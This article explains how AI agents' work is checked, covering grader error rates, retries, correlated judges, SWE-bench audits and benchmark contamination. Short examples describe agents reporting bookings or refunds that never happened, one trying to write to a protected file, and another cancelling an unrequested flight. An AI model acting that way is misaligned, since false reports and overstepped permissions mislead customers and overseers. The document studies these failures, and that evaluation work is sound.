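# Verifying the Work of AI Agents: Matching Tests, Diffs, Citations and Record Checks to the Task

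## What it means to check an agent's work

An AI agent is an AI model that works through many steps with tools and can change things outside the conversation. Companies use agents to repair software, research questions and change customers' bookings. Checking an agent's work means finding out, after it stops, whether it did what it was asked to do and whether it did anything else. Much of this checking is automated because nobody has time to review every job by hand, but passing an automated check often isn't enough to show that the job is done.

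*Demystifying evals for AI agents*, Anthropic's guide to testing agents, gives the example of a customer who asks an airline's agent to book a flight. The agent searches the timetable, calls a booking tool and writes "Your flight has been booked." The agent has succeeded only if a reservation exists in the database, and the message alone doesn't prove that one does.

The customer's request and the criteria for success make up the *task*. A *run* is one attempt at the task. A model's output varies between attempts, so the same agent may succeed on one run and fail on the next, and a verdict on one run does not apply to the others. The *trace* is the full record of a run, made up of messages, tool calls and their results. The *final state* is the condition of the files, database records and settings when the run ends. A *check* is any procedure that classifies a run or its results as pass or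 fail.

Some checks are small enough to cover a single tool action. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) describes one that reads the state after the action and returns true, false or unknown, depending on whether the action had its intended effect. The check can return "unknown" because some systems take a while to show a change that has already gone through. It only reads the state, so repeating it is harmless.

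### The report, the trace and the final state

An agent's own report is the easiest evidence to read but the weakest, because it comes from the agent being checked. *Callability Is Not Operability* (2026) distinguishes the result an agent reports from the authoritative state of the world. An agent may report a booking that does not exist, or report a failure when the booking went through. A customer who believes the false report of failure and books elsewhere ends up with two tickets.

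The trace is better because it shows whether the agent called the booking tool, for which date and passenger, and what reply came back. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) sorts an agent's actions into reading, writing (changing something) and communicating. It defines "execution consistency" as the requirement that the agent's claims about its actions match the reads and writes it made. An agent that announces a refund without calling the refund tool fails on that comparison alone.

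A trace records a tool's reply, which may not show what actually happened. *AGIBenchmark* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) deliberately builds this gap into a benchmark, a standard set of test tasks. In some runs, the first call to a booking tool returns a status such as "pending", with a note that confirmation is still to come. The booking went through in one version of the task and not in the other, but the agent sees the same text in both. Booking again may leave the traveller with two tickets, while stopping and reporting success may leave them with none. The trace fits both versions equally well until somebody lists the traveller's bookings to see whether the first one went through.

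The final state shows whether the reservation exists. The scoring program in AGIBenchmark therefore uses the final state and a log of events to decide whether a task is complete, and Zhu and colleagues exclude the agent's own description of its actions. But the final state holds little information about how the agent reached the result. Two runs can leave identical records even if only one agent asked the customer before charging the card.

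An agent's report is poor evidence about the booking, but the report itself also needs checking because customers act on what it tells them. A correct booking with the wrong departure time in the message is still bad work. In one of AGIBenchmark's travel tasks, Zhu and colleagues require the itinerary that the agent sends to match the final bookings.

### What coding, research and service agents leave behind

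When a coding agent changes software, a reviewer can read the changes as a *diff*, a line-by-line listing of what was added, removed or altered between two versions of the files. The agent may also leave a request to merge the change, and its trace holds the output of any tests it ran. Software is unusual in that a reviewer can run it and watch what happens, and for that reason Anthropic regards automatic tests as the natural way to grade a coding agent's work.

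*Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) describes "deep research" agents as systems that search the web on their own and answer requests with long, cited reports. In *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents*, Yu, Tang and colleagues (2026) reduce the process to two tools. One sends a query to a search engine and returns titles, addresses and snippets, and the other fetches a page's content. The agent gathers what it finds into a pool of evidence and writes the report from it.

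A research run leaves the report, its citations and, if somebody keeps the trace, the pages as the agent saw them. The saved pages matter because a live page can change after the run. There is usually no code to execute and no customer record to compare. What counts as thorough also depends on who asked, and Anthropic points out that a market scan and a scientific report call for different standards.

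A customer service agent leaves behind changed records and a conversation, and both need checking. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) set a pattern for later work: an agent for an airline or a shop talks with a simulated customer, follows a written policy, and reads or changes a database through tools. The scoring program compares the final database with the expected one and searches the agent's messages for information the customer needed.

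*τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) adds a telephone company whose customers can also act, for example by switching off airplane mode when the agent suggests it. The simulated phone has a recorded state separate from the company's database, so the record that shows whether the agent solved the problem may be on the customer's phone.

### Four questions about a finished run

After the task, the requested change must exist and have the right values. This condition is called the *postcondition*. For a trip in AGIBenchmark, Zhu and colleagues require exactly one valid outbound ticket, one valid return ticket and a suitable hotel stay, all within budget. Requiring only that a ticket exists would be a much weaker postcondition, because it would accept a ticket for the wrong day.

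**Is everything else unchanged?** The *frame condition* requires everything the task did not ask to change to stay as it was. *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers* (Abrich, 2026) defines a correct run as one that meets both this condition and the postcondition, which is that the requested change was made. Suppose a customer asks an airline's agent to move Tuesday's outbound flight to Wednesday, and the agent does so but also cancels the return flight. Someone who checks only for the Wednesday booking will find it, with the right name and fare. The postcondition holds, but the cancelled return violates the frame condition.

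The idea is older than AI agents and comes from logic. John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes posed the "frame problem" in 1969. *The Frame Problem Today*, a 1986 note by McCarthy, describes it as the problem of how to avoid stating what an action does not change. Moving a block, for example, does not normally change its colour. People take this for granted, but a formal description has to include it somehow. One can write out every such statement for a handful of actions and properties, but for fifty actions and two hundred properties there could be close to ten thousand.

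*On the frame problem in procedure specifications* (Borgida, Mylopoulos and Reiter, 1995) examines the problem in software, where a description of what a procedure must do also needs some way to cover what it must not change. Anyone who checks an agent's work faces the same difficulty, because the customer names one change and nobody lists everything that should stay the same.

Duplicating a correct result also breaks the frame condition. In an example from Abrich, a user wants payment requests sent to the coworkers who still owe their share of a dinner. The correct run sends three requests. A run that repeats the last one still includes every request the user wanted, with the right person and amount, but it adds a fourth. This is why Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) advise designers who compare final states to check irrelevant states as well as relevant ones in *Establishing Best Practices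 for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*.

**Process compliance** means that the agent took the required steps, stayed within its permissions and made the required disclosures on the way to its result. *CXBench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes two agents that file the same dispute over an unauthorised bank transaction. The bank requires customers to confirm oral complaints in writing, so a US rule, Regulation E, obliges it to tell the customer about this requirement and where to send the confirmation. Only one of the agents does this. The dispute records are identical, so the two runs can be told apart only by reading the conversation in the trace.

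Zhu and colleagues describe a coding agent whose repair passes every test, although the agent had earlier tried to write to a protected file. Under their rules, a forbidden step still counts as a violation even if the agent later corrects it.

Anthropic advises against requiring a particular sequence of tool calls, because agents regularly find valid approaches that nobody anticipated. A check of the steps an agent took should cover whether it gave any notice the law requires, but usually not the order in which it opened files.

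**Did anything happen that no check covers?** An *external effect* is an effect on people or systems outside the state that the check covers. In the dinner example, the duplicate request also sends an extra notification. Deleting that request afterwards would correct the database, but a real coworker might have already seen the notification and paid twice.

A check can cover only what someone chose to record. If Barres and colleagues had not given the simulated phone its own state, their scoring program could not have read whether airplane mode was on. Checkers can read more of the environment or limit the agent's access to it, but neither proves that nothing happened in the unrecorded part.

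The four questions fit research agents less neatly than other agents. The postcondition is a report that answers the request with claims its sources support, which is much harder to define than the postcondition for a ticket. The frame condition is nearly empty when the agent only reads, but it matters when the agent revises an existing document. In one such task in AGIBenchmark, Zhu and colleagues protect certain paragraphs from editing. The external effect may be the most serious of the four here, since somebody may make a decision based on a false sentence.

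### Graders and their mistakes

A grader applies the criteria and gives the verdict. Anthropic divides graders into programs, AI models and people. A program might query the reservation database for the passenger's name. Programs are fast and give the same verdict every time on the same evidence, but they tend to reject valid answers in a form their author did not foresee. Anthropic mentions one that expected "96.124991…" and penalised "96.12".

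A *model judge* is an AI model that grades another model's work against written criteria. It can assess free text, such as whether an agent explained a refund clearly. It may give different verdicts on the same run, so users need to compare its verdicts with those of human experts before they rely on it. Getting experts to grade the work is slow and expensive.

Any of the three can examine the report, the trace or the final state, and developers often use several on one task. For example, in CXBench, Yu and colleagues use a program to check the order of events and the agent's permissions, and a model judge to check requirements about wording, such as a ban on misleading promises.

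Every grader makes two kinds of mistake. A *wrong pass* (a false positive in statistics) accepts a run that did not do the task properly, and a *wrong fail* rejects a run that did. Doing the task properly means doing the whole task, including all four questions, so a wrong pass can occur even when the check has no bug. For example, a program may correctly find no difference between a filed dispute and the expected record, but accepting the run on that basis is a wrong pass if the agent left out the required notice.

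When a check fails correct work, the cause is often an unclear task. Anthropic describes this problem in Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of technical tasks. If the instructions ask for a script without saying where to save it, and the tests check only one location, an agent can fail through no fault of its own.

People sometimes disagree about whether work that failed a check was actually wrong. In a flight-booking task from Barres and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy. It failed the evaluation as written, but in Anthropic's view it had found a better solution for the customer. The airline might well disagree, since it wrote the policy for a reason. Someone has to decide whose interests the task serves before any grader can settle the question.

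The two mistakes also have different consequences. A failed run tends to get a second look, while a passed one goes to the customer or into the product, where an error may surface only when it hurts somebody. How likely a passed run is to be correct depends on how often the check makes each mistake and how often the agent succeeds.

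## How much a passed check tells you

If the airline's database holds no reservation, the agent has not booked the flight. Passing a check for the reservation is therefore necessary for success but not sufficient, because the agent may have booked twice or charged the wrong card. The same is true of most checks on agents' work. Occasionally a run does the task correctly but fails the check, as with the Terminal-Bench tests that looked for a script in only one place. Much more often, a run passes and is still wrong somewhere, because a check covers only some of the requirements and only some of the ways to break them.

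The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra (1972) said in his lecture *The Humble Programmer* that testing is very effective at showing that a program has bugs but "hopelessly inadequate for showing their absence". In another lecture, *On the reliability of programs*, he gave the example of his university's computer, which multiplied pairs of 27-bit numbers. Trying all 2^54 pairs at 2^14 multiplications a second would take about 30,000 years. Any practical test of the multiplier therefore samples a negligible fraction of its inputs and can miss whole classes of critical cases.

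The essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out that if a function has a finite set of inputs, trying all of them does prove it correct. This is seldom possible with an agent's work.

Even a tester with unlimited time would need to know the right answer for every input. Testers call whatever supplies that answer a *test oracle*, and the difficulty of getting one is the *oracle problem*. Elaine Weyuker's 1982 paper *On Testing Non-Testable Programs* calls a program "non-testable" if no oracle exists or if working out the correct output is too hard in practice. Barr and colleagues reviewed the many partial remedies in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* (2015). One remedy Weyuker discussed is to write a second program separately and compare the outputs, since at least one program must be wrong wherever they differ.

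The oracle for a flight booking is easy to build because someone can write down the expected reservation in advance. A market scan has no single correct answer, so a model judge often replaces the oracle, and the judge's mistakes can also make the check's result wrong.

### The arithmetic of a pass

How likely a passed run is to be correct depends on three numbers. Let p be the share of all runs that are correct, a the share of correct runs that pass, and b the share of wrong runs that pass. Correct runs that pass then make up pa of all runs, and wrong runs that pass make up (1 − p)b. The share of passed runs that are correct is

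pa / (pa + (1 − p)b)

This is Bayes' theorem applied to a check. If a = 0.95 and b = 0.3, the check rejects one in twenty correct runs and accepts three in ten wrong ones. The table shows how the check would sort 1,000 runs at different values of p. The values of a, b and p are invented for illustration.

| Share of runs that are correct (p) | Correct runs that pass | Wrong runs that pass | Share of passed runs that are correct |
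|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 855 | 30 | 97% |
| 0.6 | 570 | 120 | 83% |
| 0.3 | 285 | 210 | 58% |
| 0.1 | 95 | 270 | 26% |

Every row uses the same check, which passes 30% of wrong runs (b = 0.3). A pass means less for a weaker agent only because more of its runs are wrong. The share of passed runs that are wrong differs from b. It is 17% when p is 0.6 and 74% when p is 0.1.

The formula also shows that reducing wrong passes would help more here than reducing wrong fails. A pass multiplies the odds that a run is correct by a/b, which is a little over three in this case. At p = 0.6, eliminating every wrong fail would leave the result at 83% after rounding, while halving b would raise it to 90%.

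Some real model judges are about as lenient as the invented check. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of errors in automatic verification, cites one that accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of correct ones on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems. It also cites a stricter scoring model, AceMath-7B-RM, that accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of correct ones. The wrong answers in that test were artificially corrupted, which may have made them easier to spot. If both sets of rates held for an agent with p = 0.6, an answer that passed would be correct 79% of the time with the lenient judge and 98% of the time with the strict one.

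A strict check loses correct work when there is no second attempt. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, studied a coding agent's repairs for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real problems reported in open-source software. With one attempt per problem, the agent solved 32.5%. When a model judge filtered the repairs at a fixed threshold, the share solved fell to 25.1%, because the judge rejected correct repairs and there was nothing to replace them.

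The value of b also depends on the model whose work is being checked. Iyengar also compared 17 models on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. The original version has few tests per problem, and a later version, HumanEval+, adds many more. Of the programs that failed the fuller tests, the original tests accepted 1.5% of those from a weak model, Vicuna-7B, and 31% of those from GPT-4o, presumably because a stronger model's mistakes are subtler.

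*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) found on the same benchmark that passing programs from weaker models were wrong more often. This can be true even though the stronger model has a higher b, because it writes far fewer wrong programs, so a smaller share of its passed programs are wrong. But an error rate measured on last year's agent may be badly out of date for this year's.

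### Retrying until something passes

When a check takes little time or compute, one simple strategy is to keep starting new runs until one passes. This works well if the check never accepts wrong work. Stroebl and colleagues give the example of a program that checks formal mathematical proofs, where wrongly rejecting a proof only means another attempt is needed. But *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), a study with up to 10,000 attempts per problem, warned that software tests are less comprehensive than proof checkers and that their mistakes matter when a model makes repeated attempts.

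Suppose half of an agent's tasks are easy, with p = 0.9, and half are hard, with p = 0.1. The check still has a = 0.95 and b = 0.3. If the agent gets one try at each of 1,000 tasks, 625 runs pass, of which 475 (76%) are correct. If it instead retries every failed task until a run passes, all 1,000 tasks end with an accepted run, but only about 613 (61%) of those runs are correct. The retries add about 138 correct results and 237 wrong ones.

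In this example, 76% of runs accepted on the first try are correct, compared with 48% of those accepted on the second and 31% of those accepted on the third. The share falls because most easy tasks pass on the first try and drop out, so later passes come mainly from hard tasks. The agent does not get worse with each try. On any attempt, a pass is correct 97% of the time for an easy task and 26% of the time for a hard one.

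Stroebl and colleagues found this pattern in real programs. They generated 200 solutions to each HumanEval problem, took the first one to pass the original tests, and ran it against the fuller tests. Solutions that took more attempts to find were more likely to be wrong, and the problems did divide sharply into easy and hard ones. The effect was steep for Llama-3.1-70B but much more gradual for the Code Llama models, and the researchers could not find an intuitive reason for the difference.

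*Mining or Synthesis?* (Rao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports similar evidence from mathematics. Human experts re-examined answers that an automatic verifier had accepted, and judged 28% wrong among those that had taken two attempts to pass, 35% among those that took three or four, and 49% among those that took five to eight. Two model judges also reviewed the accepted answers, and in the five-to-eight group they judged only 24% and 13% wrong. A team that audited its retries with either model would have found less than half of the error rate that the experts found.

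For a single task, Iyengar gives an exact formula for the chance of ending up with a correct result after N attempts. Write s = pa + (1 − p)b for the chance that any one attempt passes. The chance of a correct result is then

(1 − (1 − s)^N) × pa/s

The first factor is the chance that at least one attempt passes, which approaches 1 as the number of attempts, N, grows. The second is the share of passes that are correct. It doesn't depend on N, so it limits how often the agent can end up with a correct result. On the hard tasks in the illustration, that limit is 26%. Stroebl and colleagues concluded that if a strong model's first attempts are right more often than a weak model's accepted ones, the weak model can't catch up by retrying.

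When to stop trying depends on how much harm a wrong pass would do. Stroebl and colleagues scored a correct result as +1, no result as 0, and a wrong pass as a loss between 0 and 8. With a loss of 4, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models they plotted, even though they treated the computing as free. With a large enough loss, the best number of attempts was zero. In the illustration, a loss of only 1 is enough for the second round of attempts to lower the expected score, since slightly more than half of its passes are wrong.

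### What a second check adds

The money could also pay for a second check, and only runs that pass both would be accepted. At p = 0.6, 83% of runs that pass one check are correct. If the second check has the same a and b as the first and the two err independently, a wrong run passes both only 9% of the time (0.3 × 0.3), while a correct run does so about 90% of the time. About 94% of accepted runs are then correct. If the checks err on exactly the same runs, the figure stays at 83%. These numbers are again illustrations, and the important unknown is how close a real pair of checks comes to independence.

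Software engineers had hoped that programs written separately by different people would rarely share a fault, so that a tester could take agreement between them to mean the output was correct. Knight and Leveson tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming missile. Knight and Leveson ran every version on a million random inputs and compared the outputs with those of a heavily tested reference program.

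Each version was right on more than 99% of inputs. But at least two versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times as many as would be expected if they failed independently. Some programmers had made the same geometry mistake. When testing whether three points lie on a line, they checked for an angle of zero but forgot 180 degrees. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem may just be harder and lead different people to make the same mistakes. They added that their result might not extend to other programs.

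Model judges share mistakes too. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families how pairs of sentences relate, such as whether one contradicts the other, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with the 99.99% expected from independent errors.

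Kohli converts this into a number of "effective votes", k / (1 + (k − 1)φ), where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. Nine judges with φ = 0.391 give 2.18 effective votes, and adding more judges with the same φ could never raise that past about 2.6. These figures come from short language puzzles on which people often disagree, so they may not carry over exactly to agents' work. But Kohli also found about two effective votes on a test of judging models' responses.

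Whether more votes help seems to depend on the material. Iyengar compared a single verdict with the majority of nine, drawn at random from a pool of eight model judges. On MATH-500, a third of the wrong answers passed at least six of the eight judges. Using nine verdicts raised the acceptance rate from 93.1% to 95.5% for correct answers and from 50.7% to 53.4% for wrong ones, so the extra verdicts did not help. On GPQA, a set of science questions, the same change cut the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter and raised the final success rate by between 1.2 and 4.8 points. Voting amplifies the tendency of most judges to accept or reject an answer, and it improves the value of a pass only if it lowers the ratio b/a.

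A better second check uses different evidence from the first. For example, a query to the reservation database will catch a booking that failed after the tool replied "pending", which two models reading the same trace will both miss. *Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (2026), a follow-up to Kohli's work, looks for such signals outside the panel of judges. It argues that average correlation is a poor measure of how useful they are, because an outside signal may help only in a small, identifiable group of cases, such as those where one vote would change the verdict.

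### Requirements that no check examines

So far b has been an average over all kinds of wrong run, but for some kinds it is 1. In the dinner task, where an agent asks coworkers for their share of the bill, Abrich found that the benchmark's tests match each new payment request to an expected share by looking up who receives it. A duplicate request has the same receiver as the original, so the tests treat the two as one entry and the run passes. Running the tests again gives the same result, and so does any second check that also doesn't count the requests.

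If a check doesn't cover a requirement, and breaking that requirement doesn't affect what the check examines, then runs that meet the requirement and runs that break it pass equally often. Setting a equal to b reduces the formula to p, the share of runs that met the requirement before anyone ran the check. Suppose that 83% of passed runs meet every requirement the check covers, and that one run in ten breaks another requirement, independently of the rest. Only about 75% of the passed runs are then fully correct, and the test results would not reveal the difference.

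In an experiment in *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026), a small model wrote 32 answers to each of a set of school mathematics problems, and a grader picked one answer per problem. Random choice was correct 20.9% of the time, and a perfect grader reached 77.2%. A grader whose verdict was flipped 10% of the time reached 53.1%. A grader that checked only whether the answer had the required format reached 21.3%, almost the same as chance, although it measured a real property of the answers.

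More attempts or votes would not have helped the format grader, and they don't help with the duplicate payment request either. Abrich fixed that by adding one line to the tests to require exactly one new request for each coworker who still owes money.

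## How tests judge a code change, and how often they judge wrongly

A software test is a small program that runs part of a larger one and compares the result with the value the test's author expected. Developers write tests to check their own and each other's changes, so most large projects already have many. Reusing these tests is the easiest way to grade a coding agent. But the developers usually wrote them with one particular change in mind, and an agent may solve the same problem differently.

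### From bug report to verdict

*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) is a benchmark built from the history of 12 popular Python projects. Each project keeps its files and their past versions in a *repository*. Users report bugs or request features in an *issue*, and a developer responds with a *pull request*, a proposed change that often includes new tests. Jimenez and colleagues collected about 90,000 pull requests and kept the accepted ones that resolved an issue and changed test files. They then ran the tests before and after each fix and dropped any pull request in which no test went from failing to passing, which left 2,294 tasks.

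OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) includes a task from Django, a toolkit for building websites. According to the issue, Django's login function queries the database even when nobody has supplied a username. The agent receives the issue text and the code from before the fix. It does not see the developer's fix, called the *reference patch*, or the tests that came with it.

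The agent's edits to the code form a *patch*, a diff saved as a file. The grading program applies the patch to the original code, adds the hidden tests and runs them. The agent has resolved the task only if they all pass.

*Fail-to-pass* tests fail on the old code and should pass after the fix, so they check the postcondition. For the Django task, such a test could call the login function without a username and count the database queries. *Pass-to-pass* tests pass on the old code and should still pass after the fix, so they check part of the frame condition. One such test could log in a user with the right password.

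Both groups of tests are necessary. A patch that deleted the database lookup would stop the unnecessary queries, but nobody could log in. An empty patch would pass every pass-to-pass test but fix nothing. There is often little evidence for the fix itself. Of the tasks that Jimenez and colleagues collected, 60% have only one fail-to-pass test, while a median of 51 other tests per task check old behaviour.

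Those 51 may still be a small part of the project's tests. Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, point out that the benchmark runs only the tests in files that the developer's pull request changed. A patch can therefore pass even if it breaks a part of the project that those files don't test. They cite Wang and colleagues, who ran the whole test suites and found that some AI-written patches had done this.

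Running the whole suite (a *regression run*) would catch more of this damage, but it would also reject more correct work, because large suites tend to include tests that fail at random or need more memory than the machine has. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) narrowed the tests for 253 tasks from the whole repository to the relevant packages, which eliminated out-of-memory failures and timeouts. A team about to release a patch can investigate a few false alarms, but a benchmark grades thousands of runs automatically, so its designers have a reason to run fewer tests and miss some of the damage.

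### Tests that reject correct work

Many of the original SWE-bench tasks were unfair because the description was vague or the tests required something the description didn't mention. In 2024 OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of the tasks, with three engineers on each, and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. AI companies then quoted scores on it in their launch announcements for well over a year.

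Brand and Denain estimated in June 2025 that 5% to 10% of the 500 tasks were still faulty. They examined 40 of 85 tasks that none of five leading systems could solve, and judged 14 of those 40 invalid.

OpenAI published a larger audit on 23 February 2026. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and the company wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models. It selected 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs, and at least six experienced engineers reviewed each one. Another team rechecked every problem the engineers reported.

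The auditors found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138 tasks. In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests were too strict because they required implementation details that a correct solution didn't need. In 18.8%, the tests checked for features that weren't in the description. The other 5.1% had miscellaneous problems.

An example of an overly strict test comes from Pylint, a tool that inspects Python code and can draw diagrams of it. Issue pylint-4551 is a request for the diagrams to show the types that programmers declare in their code. The developer who fixed it wrote a new function called `get_annotation`, and the hidden tests import that function by name, although the name doesn't appear in the issue description. An agent that gives its function a different name may produce correct diagrams, but the tests will stop with an import error before checking them.

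The hidden tests for sympy-18199, a task from the SymPy mathematics library, check requirements that the task's description doesn't state. The description covers only one bug, in which a function that finds roots in modular arithmetic (arithmetic on remainders) misses the root zero in some cases. The developer's pull request fixed that bug and two others, and the tests check all three fixes. As a result, OpenAI often saw models fix the described bug and still fail the tests.

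The 59.4% figure covers only 138 of the 500 tasks. OpenAI chose tasks that a strong model had trouble with, and unfair tests are more likely among those. The 82 flawed tasks are about 16% of the benchmark, but that would be the total only if the other 362 tasks had no flaws. Few of those 362 can be impossible, since o3 solved them consistently, but some may well have tests that are too lenient. A lenient test makes a task look easy, so a search through a model's failures will tend to miss it.

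The share of flawed tasks also differs from the share of wrong verdicts, because some verdicts on a flawed task are right. An agent that happens to choose the name `get_annotation` can pass the Pylint task, and an agent that writes bad code deserves to fail it. The audit shows that a, the share of correct runs that pass, must be very low on some tasks, but it doesn't give a value for a.

### SWE-Bench Pro and its repair

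OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark from the data company Scale AI. *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) describes 1,865 problems from 41 repositories. According to Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro*, 731 of them are public, 276 come from 18 startups' private codebases, and Scale holds back the other 858. The reference patches average 107 lines, compared with 33 in SWE-bench. Human experts also added a list of requirements to each task and, for some tasks, an interface describing the functions to write, which should have prevented the Pylint problem.

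The next day, a post titled *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* reported a Claude-assisted audit of 100 randomly chosen tasks. Many of the tests barely checked the feature they were meant to check. In one task from NodeBB, a program for running web forums, users should be able to register with an invitation and no email address, but both tests supply an email address. Another task requires a wrong answer because the benchmark copied its tests from a time when the developers of a program called flipt had made its "is not one of" operator behave the same as "is one of".

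OpenAI followed with its own audit in July 2026, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automatic filter checked the instructions, tests and model attempts for the 731 public tasks and flagged 286. Two separate reviews then covered the flagged tasks. In one, AI agents investigated each task by reading the repository and running its tests, and a researcher made the final decision. In this review, 200 tasks were judged broken, or 27.4% of the public set. In the other, five engineers reviewed each task and judged 249 broken, or 34.1%.

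OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and retracted its recommendation. These percentages are shares of the whole public set, unlike the 59.4% in the earlier audit, but they may be too low because neither review included the 445 tasks that the filter had let through.

Some of the faults were tiny. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes a task whose instructions specify one space but whose hidden test requires two, so an agent that follows the instructions fails.

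The two reviews differed most on lenient tests. The engineers named low test coverage as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1% for the agent pipeline, a difference of about 39 tasks. This may be because spotting a lenient test requires a reviewer to imagine a bad patch that would pass, and some reviewers try harder than others. A test that rejects good work is easier to spot because the reviewer can read a solution it rejected.

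By the time of the audit, the best score on the public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks were broken, then at least one task in ten was both broken and passed. Some of those passes may have come from lenient tests, and others from lucky guesses or from the model already having the answer.

The benchmark's makers published a revised version in October 2026. Dan and colleagues at Scale AI and Reflection AI, including a lead author on the original, cite OpenAI's estimate but based the revision on their own review of all 731 tasks. They repaired 391 tasks and removed 89. The table groups these 480 by main defect.

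| Main defect | Repaired | Removed | Usual effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests require something the instructions don't state | 119 | 22 | Correct work fails |
| Instructions contradict the tests | 10 | 5 | Correct work fails |
| Faulty grading program or environment | 228 | 19 | Correct work fails |
| Instructions give away part of the solution | 18 | 4 | Task is too easy |
| Tests are too weak | 1 | 33 | Incomplete work passes |
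| Other | 15 | 6 | Varies |

For most tasks in the largest group, the team changed only the grading files, for example to run fewer irrelevant tests, so the 66% figure should not be read as the share of tasks that were broken. By contrast, *One to More, More to One* (2026) dropped only 113 of the 731 tasks, because it required published evidence against each one. The count depends heavily on how much proof a reviewer wants and whether a task that needs only a small repair counts as defective.

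Dan and colleagues usually rewrote the instructions and left the hidden tests unchanged. A second engineer, who had seen neither the original task nor the reference patch, then wrote a solution from the new instructions. The team kept the edit only if that solution passed. In one task, an agent had to report the name of a Mac application. The tests expected "Sample", but the instructions led agents to report "Sample.app". None of the systems the team had tried earlier had solved the task. After the engineers added an instruction to remove ".app", all five systems they tried solved it.

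Claude Opus 5 passes all but four of the 642 remaining tasks (99.4%), so at most 0.6% of its runs can be wrong fails. This result is much weaker evidence about wrong passes. Dan and colleagues removed the weakly tested tasks they found, including one that a cache that never stored anything would have passed. They strengthened the tests in only one case, by adding a single condition.

*Longtail-SWE* (2026) describes a model judge's audit of 364 tasks from another collection, SWE-rebench V2. The judge reported insufficient test coverage in 88.7% of them and unstated requirements in 82.4%. A judge that faults so many tasks may be too strict, but human evidence also suggests that the tests used to judge patches are often too weak. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) reports that project maintainers would reject many patches that pass the tests.

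### When the model has seen the answer

SWE-bench is built from public code, which AI companies use to train their models. A benchmark is *contaminated* for a model if the model's training data included its tasks or solutions. In its February audit, OpenAI used GPT-5 to prompt three other models and check what they had memorized. Given a fragment of the Django login issue, GPT-5.2 reproduced the new condition from the reference patch. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from another project's code word for word. Given only a task's ID, Gemini 3 Flash produced the description and the patch, including line numbers.

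OpenAI picked these examples because they were striking, so they don't show how common memorisation is. In *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026), people revealed the description of each SWE-bench Verified task to a model a little at a time and checked whether the model produced details it hadn't yet been told. Every model examined showed clear signs of leakage on more than 65% of the tasks, and recalled parts of the actual patch or tests on at least 18%.

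Memory of a project's later code is especially useful when a test is unfair. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them requires a parameter named `edit_only`, which the description doesn't explicitly ask for. In its reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that Django added a parameter of that name around version 4.1. A good engineer who didn't know Django's later history would probably have failed, so passing this test depends more on memory than on skill.

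A memorised patch can still be correct, so for somebody who only wants that bug fixed, a pass is as good as before. But the score is misleading when people use it to predict how an agent will do on code it has never seen. In the formula for passed runs, a contaminated benchmark gives too high a value for p, the share of runs that are correct. A company that applies this p to its private code will also trust each pass too much.

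Chen and colleagues tried to measure how much familiarity helps. They disguised the repositories by renaming files and functions, reordering definitions, rewriting the code near the bug and rewording the issue, but kept what the code did the same. A class called `QuerySet`, for example, might become `LedgerSuite`. A translator restored the original names in the agent's commands before they ran, and the researchers graded the final patch with the usual tests.

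All four models scored lower on the disguised code, by 6.0 to 14.4 percentage points. GPT-5.4-mini fell from 46.8% to 35.6%, and DeepSeek-v4-Flash from 72.8% to 66.8%. The researchers tested each kind of disguise separately on three of the models. Changing the names lowered scores the most, while rewording the issue made little or no difference. Agents also had to search much longer. In one Django task, the agent took 217 actions instead of 37 to arrive at the same patch.

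Strange names might make any code harder to work with, familiar or not. To test this, Chen and colleagues gave GPT-5.4-mini 110 issues from after its release. It solved 17.27% both with and without the disguise. That supports the memory explanation, but 17.27% of 110 is only 19 tasks. If the disguise had reduced the model's passes by the same proportion as before, it would have solved four or five fewer tasks, and chance could easily hide a difference that small. They also tested only one model this way.

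With the disguise, the models kept about 75% to 92% of their original scores. Familiarity seems to explain part of their success on SWE-bench Verified, but probably not most of it. However, the disguise may not remove all the effects of memorization.

Scale Labs tried to prevent contamination in SWE-Bench Pro by choosing public projects whose licences might discourage companies from training on them. When OpenAI recommended the benchmark, it had found some contamination, but much less than in SWE-bench Verified, and no model had reproduced a complete patch.

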